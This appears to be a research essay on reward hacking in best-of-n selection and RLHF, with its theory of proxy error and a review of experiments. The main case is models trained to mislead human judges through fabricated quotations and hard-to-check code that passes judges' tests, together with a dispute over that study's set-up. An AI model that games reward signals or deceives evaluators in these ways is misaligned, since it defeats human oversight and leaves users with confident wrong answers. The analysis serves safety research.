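Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, distinguish four ways in which average true reward, their name for true value, can change as n grows. It can keep rising, rise and then fall ("reward hacking"), fall and then rise ("reward grokking"), or fall from the start ("immediate decline").

In one toy example of reward hacking, true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), where u is an output's score rank from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). True reward therefore rises with the score over most of the range, then drops to zero at the top. If it is scaled so that the best output has a true reward of 1, a random output averages 0.19. Choosing the highest-scoring of n outputs raises the average to a peak of 0.68 at n = 12 and n = 13, but it falls to 0.32 by n = 80.

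They also claim a theorem, which is that for any bounded, non-negative true reward the curve has at most one turning point. As they word it in 2025, this is too strong. Let the true reward at score rank u be 0.1 + u − 1.5u¹⁰ + 1.5u¹⁰⁰, which always lies between 0 and 1.1. Its average under best-of-n is

0.1 + n/(n + 1) − 1.5n/(n + 10) + 1.5n/(n + 100).

This rises from 0.48 at n = 1 to 0.55 at n = 3, falls to 0.29 at n = 28, then rises towards 1.1.

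The gap in the proof is in its use of a theorem that limits how often an average can change sign when one fixed function is averaged under a family of distributions. The function in the proof is not fixed, because it contains a factor that changes with n. Integration by parts still proves a weaker claim, that the curve for best-of-n has no more turning points than true reward has as a function of score rank. So if true reward rises with the score up to some rank and then falls, the curve has at most one peak.

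Khalaf and colleagues assign the four regimes using only the two ends of the score range. If true reward rises with score at both the bottom and the top, they predict steady improvement. If it rises at the bottom and falls at the top, they predict reward hacking. In the counterexample it rises at both ends, but best-of-28 is much worse than a random draw. The bottom end can also mislead, because it governs the curve for n close to zero, while in practice n is at least 1. Suppose true reward rises with score over the lowest tenth of outputs and falls steadily over the rest. The rule predicts reward hacking, but the turning point lies below n = 1, so best-of-2 is already worse than a random draw. The four regimes are still useful descriptions of the curves, but the slopes at the two ends aren't enough to tell which one a given reward model will produce.

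### Measured curves

The AlpacaFarm project, which simulates human feedback with models, had already found in 2023 that best-of-n can deteriorate at small n. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the project saw performance get worse beyond n = 16 when 25% of the preference labels were wrong, which is about the rate at which real annotators disagree. Sixteen draws stay within 1.8 nats of the base distribution, well below the roughly 10 nats that Hilton and Gao gave for reinforcement learning.

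If true quality falls beyond n = 16, best-of-32 is worse than best-of-16, but both may still be better than a single draw. Independent error can produce this pattern if it is heavy-tailed, because the gain can grow at first and then shrink back towards zero as the largest errors increasingly determine which candidate is chosen. But independent error can't push average true quality below its level at n = 1. A curve that drops below its starting point therefore refutes premise 3 for the scores in question. If the curve rises and then falls only part of the way back, it is weak evidence about the premise. This conclusion also holds for averages over many prompts, because independent error can't cause an expected loss on any single prompt.

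In the first of two experiments, Khalaf and colleagues deliberately built a faulty proxy. They generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and treated a reward model's scores as the truth. The proxy agreed with those scores except among the best summaries, where it reversed the order. The reversed share ranged from the top 20% down to the top 5%. As n, the number of candidates, increased, true reward rose at first and eventually fell. With only the top 5% reversed, plain best-of-n was behind a gentler selection rule, tuned with the true scores, from about n = 50, and the gentler rule did about 10% better. The proxy's error depended on true value only among the best summaries, but the effect appeared at only moderately large n.

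In the second experiment, the proxies' faults arose from training. A 1.4-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open language model, wrote 12,600 candidate responses to each of 1,000 prompts. AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, served as the gold standard. Khalaf and colleagues then trained proxies, which were Pythia models with 44 million parameters, to predict which of two responses AlpacaRM would score higher. They varied the number of training pairs from 10,000 to 80,000, left the labels clean or flipped a quarter of them at random, and repeated each setting with four random seeds. Each proxy then scored the responses to 800 prompts.

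In many runs, true reward rose and then fell as n increased. This pattern was more pronounced with flipped labels and when the proxy had fewer training pairs. In other runs, true reward fell from the start, so the best choice was n = 1, which ignores the proxy. In a few more, it fell or stayed flat over small and medium n and then rose suddenly. Khalaf and colleagues don't report how many runs declined immediately, so the experiment shows that an ordinary training procedure can produce such proxies, but not how often it does.

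By the argument above, the proxies in those runs had errors that depended on the gold score, and no rescaling of the proxy would have made the errors independent. The cause is less clear. Random flipping doesn't by itself reverse a ranking, since the better response is still labelled as better three times out of four, so the reversal must have come from what the small models generalised from their labels or from which responses ended up near the top. Khalaf and colleagues suggest tentatively, without testing it, that with less data the errors vary more sharply between outputs, which can give a deceptive gain at small n. With more data, they suggest, the errors show up early and true reward declines at once.

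The proxies were very small by current standards, and stronger reward models may well make this kind of mistake less often. But the gold standard is also a model, so the experiment, like that of Gao and colleagues, leaves out every error the gold standard makes about an answer's true quality. If AlpacaRM gave the tenant's brisk wrong answer an 8, a proxy that learned to do the same would count as accurate, and its curve would rise as selection gave her more such answers.

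## What dependence changes under strong selection

Most theorems about imperfect scores describe the average true value of outputs scoring above a threshold t, in the limit as t goes to infinity. Choosing among ten answers is far from that limit, but the theorems show which properties of the error determine the outcome and how much the favorable results depend on the error being independent of the true value.

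An output of value v scores above t when its error is at least t − v. Among the outputs that survive the threshold, those of value v therefore appear in proportion to

(share of base outputs with value v) × P(E ≥ t − v, given V = v).

If error is independent of value, the error distribution in the second factor is the same for every output, and better outputs have an advantage because they need a smaller error. That advantage may disappear if error depends on value, because the distribution can then differ from one output to the next.

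### Independent error

If one output is worth a point more than another, it needs a smaller error to pass the selection threshold. When the threshold is 3 points above the worse output's value, the worse output needs an error of 3 and the better one needs an error of 2. If the errors follow a standard normal distribution, the better output is 17 times as likely to pass. With the threshold 6 points above, it is about 290 times as likely. If the chance of an error above x instead falls as e⁻ˣ, the better output is 2.7 times as likely to pass at every threshold. If that chance falls as 1/x³, the better output's advantage shrinks as the threshold rises, from 3.4 times at 3 points to 1.7 at 6 and 1.03 at 100.

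Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential and V has no upper bound, average V among the surviving outputs grows without limit as selection strengthens. They state a similar result for RLHF as the penalty β goes to zero, if error and value are both light-tailed. They also prove that when the error is heavy-tailed and its tail is heavier than V's by a large enough margin, average V returns to its level before selection. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical appendix to Thomas and Kwa's post, explains that extreme errors are then so much easier to find than extreme value that all of the selection goes into finding errors.

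El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work through several pairs of distributions of value and error. When values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, average value rises as selection strengthens, then drops sharply back to where it began. With an exponential error, it rises to a plateau. If the error's exponential rate is 10, the plateau is at 0.90, compared with 0.50 for a random output. If value has a heavier tail than the error, the highest scores mostly reflect real value.

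El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law "strong" when score and value become negatively correlated among the top outputs, and they say further optimisation is then harmful. If the error is independent, the harm is only relative to stopping earlier, because average value can't fall below its starting level, as the previous section showed. A reader of Thomas and Kwa's post objected that "catastrophic" was the wrong word for ending up where you started. One of the two replied that they had in mind "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses an old skill while learning a new one. They added that alignment training that leaves a model no better aligned than the base model is a bad outcome for whoever was relying on it.

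Heavy tails also weaken the protection that comes from staying close to the base distribution, and Kwa and colleagues show this without assuming that error and value are independent. Suppose a score exceeds x with probability 1/x³ under the base distribution. A trained model could raise the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand. This would add 1.5 points to the average score with a KL divergence of only about 0.013 nats from the base distribution, compared with 0.19 for best-of-2. If value is light-tailed, such a small shift barely changes its average, so nearly all of the apparent improvement is error.

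### Normal error that depends on value

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that value and error are normally distributed but not necessarily independent. Among outputs whose proxy score exceeds a high threshold m, the average true value is about m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a and b are the variances of value and error and c is their covariance. This average is still proportional to m, and they conclude that dependence doesn't change the nature of Goodhart's effect when value and error are light-tailed.

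The conclusion depends on the assumption that a is greater than b. The fraction is negative only when c is below −a, and a covariance can't exceed √(ab) in size, which is less than a whenever a is greater than b. The assumption therefore rules out the harmful case. Without it, we could have a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5. The fraction is then −0.25, so outputs scoring above 10 are worth about −2.5 on average, and outputs scoring above 20 about −5. Independent errors with the same variance would have given about +2 and +4. Light tails don't prevent this loss, because it grows in proportion to the threshold, just as the gain did.

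The same assumption explains why negative covariance looks helpful in their analysis. The derivative of the fraction with respect to c has the sign of b − a. Lowering c raises the average value at a given score when value varies more than error (a > b), and reduces it when error varies more.

With a fixed number of candidates, the normal formula from the previous section applies, and average value rises in proportion to (a + c)/√(a + b + 2c). The derivative with respect to c has the same sign as b + c, so lowering c from zero reduces the gain until c reaches −b, and lowering it further increases the gain again. If error varies more than value, c can never get as low as −b, so making the covariance more negative always reduces the gain. The next table uses a = 1 and b = ¼, the case where negative covariance looks best.

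| Covariance c | Average V at a score of 3 | Outputs that score above 3 | Gain in V from best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +¼ | 2.1 | 1 in 86 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 2.4 | 1 in 274 | 1.38 |
| −¼ | 3.0 | 1 in 3,760 | 1.33 |
| −½ | 6.0 | 1 in a billion | 1.54 |

Further down the table, a score of 3 indicates a higher true value, but such scores become so rare that ten draws almost never include one. In the last row, the rater halves every score. A 3 from her indicates a very high true value, yet best-of-10 gains only as much as it would with error-free scores. Drawing until an answer passes a fixed score would capture the higher value, but it would take many more draws.

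### Heavy-tailed error that depends on value

When error is independent of value, heavy-tailed error can at worst stop selection from raising average value. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which dependence makes selection lower it. Value follows an exponential distribution, and error follows a Pareto distribution, which is a power law that starts at some minimum. The score is value plus error (M = G + ξ in their notation). As the selection threshold rises, the average value of the selected outputs falls to the lowest level possible. Counterintuitively, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter.

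We can see how this might happen by pairing values and errors in opposite order, so that the output with the largest error has the lowest value, and so on. Let values be exponential with mean 1, and let an error exceed x with probability x⁻ᵅ. The outputs with errors above x are then the lowest-valued fraction x⁻ᵅ, and their values lie between zero and roughly x⁻ᵅ. A lighter tail means a larger α, so huge errors are rarer and the outputs that have them rank lower by value.

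Average value can rise under moderate selection before it falls toward its limit. With α = 3, outputs that score above 5 make up the top 2.6% and have an average value of 3.5, because most of them are excellent outputs with small errors. About one output in 900 scores above 10, and the average there is 1.1, roughly the same as without selection. The average drops to 0.34 above 12 and 0.001 above 20. With the lighter tail α = 5, outputs above 20 still average 0.35, so the lighter tail does better over this range even though its average eventually falls faster. Someone choosing among forty outputs would gain a good deal from either rater and would have no reason to suspect a problem.

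The average value of the selected outputs can even fall without limit as selection gets stronger, although the rater is unbiased at every level of quality. Thomas and Kwa's post leaves constructing such a rater as an exercise, and *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives a solution. In a simple version, values follow a symmetric two-sided exponential distribution around zero, and the rater scores every good output correctly. An output worth −k gets either k² or −k² − 2k with equal probability, so its average score is −k, but a terrible output gets a very high score half the time. Outputs scoring above 4, the top 4%, are worth −1.3 on average, and those scoring above 100 are worth −11 on average.

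That rater's errors become enormous as outputs get worse, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the average value of selected outputs can go to minus infinity even when the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value. In their example, the negative of value follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the average value before selection is −1. The error follows a power law whose tail gets slightly heavier as value falls, and at extreme thresholds this difference outweighs the rarity of very bad outputs.

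The average value falls extremely slowly, though. By a rough calculation, the values that dominate above a threshold m lie near −√(ln m). If the error has variance 1, a threshold of a million gives an average value of only about −3, and reaching that threshold would take more than 10¹⁸ draws. So this theorem is a reason to worry about unlimited search, but worries about choosing among ten drafts have to rest on other grounds, such as the group of overrated wrong answers in the previous section.

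### A smaller error that gives a worse result

Thomas wrote in the comments on the post that independence was a strong assumption, and that he wouldn't be surprised by a theorem that replaced it with a weaker one. He suggested assuming that V is reasonably well behaved and that the error is light-tailed at every value of V. A reply gave a counterexample, which Kwa and colleagues repeat in a footnote. In it, V follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The rater's errors are unbiased and light-tailed at every value of V, but average V does not grow without limit as selection gets stronger.

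The limit is 1, not 0 as stated in both the reply and the footnote. Outputs with V above 1 are scored without error, so they pass a high threshold t only if V itself exceeds t, and the chance of that shrinks roughly as exp(−t²/2). An output with V = v between −1 and 1 can pass because of its error, and that chance shrinks far more slowly, roughly as exp(−(t − v)²/8). Nearly all outputs above a high threshold therefore have V between −1 and 1. Within that group, the expression contains the factor exp(tv/4), which gives increasing weight to values of v near the maximum of 1 as t rises.

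The table compares this rater with one whose errors are independent of V and have variance 4 for every output. Within each row, the share of outputs kept is the same for both raters.

| Share of outputs kept | First rater's threshold | Average V, error only between −1 and 1 | Average V, independent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 1 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 14% | 2 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| 1.8% | 4 | 0.32 | 1.10 |
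| 0.13% | 6 | 0.41 | 1.47 |
| 4 in 10 million | 10 | 0.57 | 2.28 |

The first rater never makes larger errors than the second, and she makes none on about a third of outputs. She does better under light selection but much worse under stronger selection, because she never overrates an excellent output, so mediocre outputs that she overrates take nearly all the top scores. The second rater overrates excellent outputs as often as mediocre ones, which keeps the excellent ones ahead. According to the reply, success under light-tailed independent error is fragile because it requires the rater to overestimate good outputs as much as bad ones.

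The gain in the counterexample is limited but doesn't become a loss, because average V is zero at every level of the first rater's error. This is the weaker condition under which selection can't lower average value. The counterexample still shows that a rater's errors aren't necessarily safe just because they are unbiased and never extreme. The difference also appears early, among the best 14% of outputs, which a search through seven or eight candidates can reach.

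### The dispute over the assumption

Kwa and colleagues use their theorems to argue that the errors of real reward models depend on true value. They sampled scores from two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Those scores were approximately normal. When they searched for adversarial text with extremely high scores, they found only modest scores, on sequences the base model would almost never write. If the scores are light-tailed, the errors probably are too, and independent light-tailed error shouldn't make true quality fall under heavy optimisation. But Gao and colleagues had seen quality fall, so Kwa and colleagues think error and value must be dependent.

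The inference is plausible, though it has gaps they partly acknowledge. A stronger search might have found heavy tails, and the reward models Gao and colleagues used at OpenAI might have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones. The theorem also describes only the limit, so it doesn't by itself exclude a temporary fall in average value. If the errors follow a bell curve, however, independence implies that average value rises with every increase in the threshold, so any sustained fall would be evidence of dependence.

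A co-author of the original post defended independence as a starting point in the comments. Some properties of a plan raise its rating because they make it better, such as a solution to a real problem. Others, such as sophisticated words and an optimistic tone, raise the rating for no good reason. The co-author thought it reasonable for a toy model to treat these two effects as independent and add them up, while expecting reality to violate this. On this view, a trick that makes a human enter a very large number in the rating box probably has little effect on how good the plan is.

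Vanessa Kosoy, the AI alignment researcher who raised the objection about clever manipulation in her review of the post, found that implausible. She argued that people worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy behaves differently in different domains. For example, smiles usually indicate happy people, but not in a world where lifelike models of faces far outnumber people.

I think her objection is stronger than the toy justification, for a reason that doesn't need superhuman manipulation.

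Even if an optimistic tone has no effect on a plan's quality, it can still correlate with quality, as the assured tone did on the obscure legal questions. Independence requires the model to write its good and bad plans equally persuasively, and the toy justification gives no reason to expect that.

The original authors had a narrower aim than Kosoy's criticism assumes. When another reader asked about selection that makes things worse than random, one author replied that they wanted to study regressional Goodhart, which led naturally to assuming independence. They found it more interesting that things could go wrong even under such a favourable assumption. The same author considered extremal Goodhart more important overall, but couldn't think of a simple assumption about dependence that would capture it.

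A reader later asked what happens when error and value are both heavy-tailed. An author replied that without independence, the result depends mostly on how good the outputs with extremely high error are. The reader concluded that without independence we can predict effectively nothing and can justify almost any outcome after the fact.

Partial knowledge of the dependence is enough to predict some effects of strong selection. If we know nothing about it, we can't predict the effect, since the examples above include unlimited gain, a ceiling, and unlimited loss. But the normal model requires only two variances and a covariance, and a bound by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, discussed later, requires only a minimum correlation and a limit on how far the model moves. The result of a search among ten candidates depends on the average true value of the outputs that score in roughly the top tenth.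 Someone with a trustworthy way to check answers can estimate that average from a few hundred samples, without knowing anything about the tails.

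## Confident and persuasive wrong answers

When someone keeps the highest-rated of ten answers, the result depends on what the rater responds to. A rater who can check an answer responds to whether it is right, but one who can't has to go by visible features such as a confident tone, detail, length and cited evidence. This approach has some basis, because people who know a subject tend to write about it more confidently and in more detail than people who don't. But wrong answers can have these features too, and the rater will then overrate them.

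### Rating by cues

Suppose a rater can check a share k of the outputs she sees, and always judges those correctly. She approves any other output if it cites a source and rejects it if it doesn't. Let a be the share of right outputs that cite a source and b the share of wrong ones. If the outputs she can check are otherwise like the rest, then

TPR = k + (1 − k)a and FPR = (1 − k)b.

Youden's index, which has to be positive for approval to be evidence of correctness, is then

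TPR − FPR = k + (1 − k)(a − b).

Every wrong output she approves cites a source, and every right output she rejects cites none. So her errors are far from random, even though she doesn't prefer wrong answers as such.

Suppose a rater correctly judges the 20% of outputs she can check and approves the rest only if they cite a source. If 80% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones cite a source, she approves 84% of the right outputs and 32% of the wrong ones, which makes her a fairly useful rater. If the model then starts citing a source in 90% of its wrong outputs, she approves 72% of them, and the difference between her two approval rates drops from 0.52 to 0.12, even though she rates the same way as before. If she could check only 5% of outputs, the difference would be slightly negative.

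Approval counts against an answer only if the cue is more common among wrong outputs than among right ones by more than k/(1 − k). If the rater can check 20% of outputs, that gap is 25 percentage points. If she can check half, her approval never counts against an answer in this model, because the gap would have to exceed 100 points. How badly cues can mislead her therefore depends a good deal on how much she can check. The tenant's rater could have looked up the statute that the brisk answer cited by number, but a rater with ten answers to get through may not.

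Persuasive writing can do harm by adding cues to wrong answers, which raises b, or by making faults harder to find, which lowers k. The model also leaves out that the questions whose answers a rater can't check are often the ones the AI gets wrong.

A reward model trained on this rater's approvals will learn to give higher scores to answers with citations, and it may be unable to look the citations up. Model judges can also be fooled by cues that would fool few people, as the judge that accepted stock opening phrases was.

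### Sounding sure

To show that raters respond to confidence itself, an experiment has to change how sure an answer sounds without changing whether it is right. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo came close in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) by instructing language models to write more or less assertively and asking people to mark errors in the outputs. Assertiveness skewed people's perception of the rate of factual errors. They also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes outputs disproportionately more assertive. Their design doesn't hold correctness perfectly fixed, because a model told to sound assertive may also make different claims.

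Reward models can allow a cleaner comparison, because a stated level of confidence can be added to a response without changing the response itself. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) did this with existing responses and found that reward models tended to give higher scores when the stated confidence was high, regardless of the response's quality.

Such a bonus works like the four points that an earlier rater added for an assured tone. Those points made her scores misleading only where wrong answers sounded surer than right ones. These two experiments establish that raters and reward models give the bonus. The harm depends on how a particular model's confidence is spread over its right and wrong answers, which the experiments don't establish.

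Length is a similar cue. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier work in which people approved verbose, flawed answers. They also describe a model whose responses became longer and worse when it was trained with a reward learned from upvotes on StackExchange, a question-and-answer site. They class that as a failure people can notice, but their own experiment is about failures people miss.

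### Training on ratings, then asking people

Wen and colleagues distinguish three measures of an output: its correctness, the judgment of a person with limited time, and the automatic reward used in training, which imitates such judgments. Most earlier work had shown models exploiting the automatic reward. Such exploitation does less damage if people can still see that the output is bad and reject it. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary RLHF also unintentionally makes wrong outputs more convincing to people, an effect they call "U-Sophistry" (U for "unintended").

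One of their two tasks was reading comprehension. Each question was about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and had two options, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose an option and argue for it. They started with Llama-2-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned to imitate answers and arguments from an earlier study. They then used reinforcement learning to train two versions, each with a different reward model. One reward model was specific to the task and had been trained on people's evaluations of arguments about such passages. The other was general and had been trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models.

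The other task was programming. The model, fine-tuned from the seven-billion-parameter Deepseek-Coder, wrote Python programs for problems that came with 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them. There weren't enough human evaluations of programs to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues ran a pilot study to see how people judged programs. People wrote simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so the researchers rewarded the model for any program that passed the two easiest tests. This rule had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments, close to the 0.63 between one person's judgments and another's, and higher than the 0.49 between human judgments and correctness.

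The judges were 35 experienced readers hired through a freelancing site and 10 students with experience in Python. Readers had three minutes per question, while students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Readers earned twice as much for a correct judgment as for a wrong one, and students also earned more when they were right. The judges didn't know whether an output came from the initial or the trained model, and none saw the same question twice. Each judge chose one of five levels of confidence that the output was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

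For each task, they sampled 100 questions that the initial and trained models both got right, 100 that both got wrong, and 50 that only one got right. They then reweighted the judgments to match the models' usual performance.

Training raised approval by 9.4 percentage points with the general reward model, by 6.0 with the task-specific one and by 14.3 for programs. Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings, and Wen and colleagues show that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model.

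The false positive rates come only from questions that both models got wrong, roughly a hundred in each setting. The comparison is well controlled on the reading task because each question had two options, so both models had chosen the same wrong one and only their arguments differed. With the task-specific reward model, judges accepted 41.0% of the initial model's wrong answers and 65.1% of the trained model's. With the general reward model, the rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programs it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, but this comparison is less controlled because two wrong programs can be wrong in different ways and to different degrees.

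Judges also became surer of their mistakes. After training, they gave the highest confidence level to more of the wrong answers to reading questions, while they mostly gave wrong programs the level below it. Wen and colleagues suggest that the students judging the programs knew the problems were hard and were reluctant to declare any program free of bugs.

Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the readers in the two reading settings and for 90% of the programmers, so a few gullible judges can't explain the result. The evidence is weaker for the programmers because there were only ten of them (p = 0.049, against 0.003 for each reading setting). Readers used their full three minutes with both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied, so laziness doesn't explain the result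 either.

### Whether approval still signals correctness

A higher false positive rate doesn't by itself make approval worthless, because judges might also have accepted more of the right outputs. We can work this out from the share of outputs that are right (p), the share that judges approve (q) and the share that they misjudge (e). As before, q = p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR. Misjudged outputs are right ones rejected or wrong ones approved, so e = p(1 − TPR) + (1 − p)·FPR. Subtracting and adding these equations gives

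TPR = (q − e + p)/(2p) and FPR = (q + e − p)/(2(1 − p)).

For the general reward model, a later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, discussed below, puts correctness at about 52% before training and 50% after. For correctness both before and after training, the calculation uses 52% for the task-specific version, which started from the same model, and 35% for programs, a figure from the same critique. It sets the initial approval rate so that the initial false positive rate matches the measured one. This assumes that the questions both models got wrong are typical of all wrong outputs. The results are therefore approximate.

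| Setting | Error rate (e) | Right outputs approved (TPR) | Wrong outputs approved (FPR) | TPR − FPR | Approved outputs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward: before | 40.8% | 65% | 47% | +0.18 | 60% |
| Reading, general reward: after | 48.2% | 67% | 64% | +0.04 | 51% |
| Reading, task-specific reward: before | 42.9% | 55% | 41% | +0.14 | 59% |
| Reading, task-specific reward: after | 58.5% | 46% | 64% | −0.17 | 44% |
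| Programs: before | 31.3% | 66% | 30% | +0.36 | 54% |
| Programs: after | 45.7% | 65% | 52% | +0.14 | 41% |

In every setting, the estimates for the trained models are within seven points of the false positive rates that Wen and colleagues measured. The assumed approval rate has little effect on the difference between the two rates. Moving the approval rate by five points changes the difference by about 0.03 for programs and by much less for reading.

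Nearly all of the extra approval after training went to wrong outputs. Judges accepted correct programs about as often as before, but accepted incorrect ones about 22 percentage points more often. Approval was still evidence that a program was correct, but much weaker evidence than before. An approved program from the trained model had about a 41% chance of being correct, compared with 35% for any program. For the initial model's programs, approval had raised that chance to 54%.

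On the reading task, approval was only a weak sign that an answer was right, even before training. After training with the general reward model, it was almost no sign at all, and a difference of 0.04 is too small to distinguish from zero with 250 questions. With the task-specific reward, an approved answer was less likely to be right than one picked at random.

That last result needs some caution because it rests on an error rate 8.5 points above chance. Even with 250 independent judgments, the standard error would be about 3 points, and the reweighting makes it larger. The result is also stranger than the others. If the trained model defended right and wrong options equally well, a judge who could check even a few answers against the passage should still have done better than chance. A negative difference means the judges found its arguments for right options less convincing than those for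 wrong ones, and nothing in the training obviously explains that.

### What made the wrong outputs convincing

When the initial model argued for a wrong option, the flaws were often easy to notice. Wen and colleagues describe arguments that switched from defending one option to defending the other, and fabricated evidence that was irrelevant or made no sense. The trained model fabricated more convincing evidence. It also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong option, defended the same option throughout, and made subtler mistakes about cause and effect.

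One question was about redirecting funds to open-access journals, and both models chose the same wrong option. The initial model gave a general argument about savings from no longer charging readers. The trained model presented what looked like long quotations, with named economists and figures in billions of dollars. The judge agreed with the trained model and gave the statistics as a reason.

Consistency and relevant quotations are usually signs of a good argument, so it was reasonable for judges to rely on them. With only three minutes, they didn't have much else to go on. Reading a 5,000-token passage at 250 words a minute takes about 15 minutes, so no judge could read the whole passage. Judges could search it for a quotation, but a genuine quotation may not support the conclusion drawn from it.

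The trained model's wrong programs misled people in a different way. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow than the initial model's, so judges had trouble following the logic and relied on their own tests. In the cases that Wen and colleagues show, the trained model's wrong programs passed every test a judge wrote, typically three to five, while the initial model's failed the first one. In one pair, the program the judge accepted passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, and the one the judge rejected passed 58.3%. The trained model also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

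In the cue model, the arguments mainly raised b, the share of wrong outputs that look right. The tangled programs raised b and also lowered k, because they were harder to check. Having fewer obvious slips, normally an improvement, removed evidence that had let judges reject programs that were wrong for other reasons.

Wen and colleagues point out that a developer who checks a few outputs by hand is subject to the same effect. They also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activations instead of its text. Such detectors had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a trigger. On the RLHF-trained model, the detector did little better than chance.

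### Rewarding correctness instead

If the imperfect reward caused the persuasion, training on correctness should produce less of it. Wen and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning, rewarding only right answers or programs that passed all the tests, and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the 250 questions.

Correctness went up. Approval rose only slightly in one task and fell in the other, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had under the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, the model was not rewarded for explaining itself well, and judges often found its arguments unconvincing and answered that they were unsure. On the programming task, judges became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

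This is good evidence that the reward made the difference, because the reinforcement learning was otherwise the same. It also shows that a model could become more accurate on the reading task yet get no more approval from the people judging it, or even less, because it hadn't learned to sound right.

### The dispute over the set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the experiment provides little evidence about how strongly ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, because faults in the set-up left the model with little to learn except persuasion. They don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

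They first ran the original code for the reading task with the general reward model and got a similar result. The reward rose during training while accuracy fell somewhat. But the trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The initial model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

During training, the code cut off the passages after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough to answer the questions, and it classified 86–88% of the examples as not containing enough. A model that guessed on those questions and got all the others right would be correct about 57% of the time, so there was little accuracy to gain. That still leaves some room for the improvement Wen and colleagues saw when they rewarded correctness.

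During training, neither reward model received the passage, only the question, the two options and the model's argument. This put k close to zero for both, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but had little basis for scoring its correctness.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the experiment by switching to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, giving the full passage to both the model and the reward model, and having the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, along with the reward. According to the post's appendix, they also prompted the reward model to trust only quotations that an automatic check had matched to the passage, which would remove much of the benefit of inventing evidence.

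To find out how much the missing text mattered, they kept the new model but went back to the shortened passages and the reward model that had no access to them. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it didn't fall as the reward rose, so the pattern they called reward hacking didn't appear. This fits poorly with their summary's claim that the reward hacking in the original experiment was entirely due to the missing text, because restoring the fault should then have brought the reward hacking back. The test does show that the missing text prevented the model from becoming more accurate. The small fall in accuracy in the original experiment must also have depended on something else, perhaps the older model or the lack of reasoning before the answer.

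A larger gap is that no people judged the repaired experiment's outputs. Chandna and colleagues argue that a model has to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people. Yet a model can become more accurate overall while its remaining mistakes become more convincing, and 28% of the repaired model's answers were still wrong. It is unknown whether people would accept those answers more readily than the initial model's wrong answers. The replication also covers only one of the three settings, because each run needed eight large processors for about three days.

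The criticism is weaker for programs. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have rewarded dense programs that people find hard to read. But in the LessWrong version of the critique, Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programs. The reward for programs also wasn't blind in the way the reading rewards were, because it depended on running the program on two real tests.

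Wen and colleagues replied in the same post that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories may still do it. They had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document against every answer. They stood by their claim that the deception was unintended, but acknowledged that intention is a matter of degree. They also described their trained model as a "model organism", a model that researchers build to study a particular failure.

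A reader objected that the original paper presented its training as standard practice and contrasted it with studies that use rewards designed to fail. Other papers then cited it as a natural example. The objection is fair. Using a blind reward model is defensible because many real raters can't check what they rate, but Wen and colleagues should have told readers that it couldn't check anything.

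The reading results probably overestimate how much ordinary RLHF increases persuasion. But the faults were in the training, and the judges, who had the full passage in front of them, still accepted the same wrong option much more often when the trained model argued for it. Regardless of how the model came to write those arguments, this shows that human raters' errors depend on how a wrong answer is presented, and that a model with seven billion parameters can exploit this dependence.

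### From training to a choice among a few samples

The study's results may not apply to stronger models or to judges with more time. Both models were small, and the next sections discuss whether stronger models make the problem worse or better. The judges had only three minutes, and Wen and colleagues didn't test longer limits. In the cue model, extra time raises k and should help. But the people whose ratings developers collect may spend only about a minute on each comparison, so three minutes isn't obviously an unfair test.

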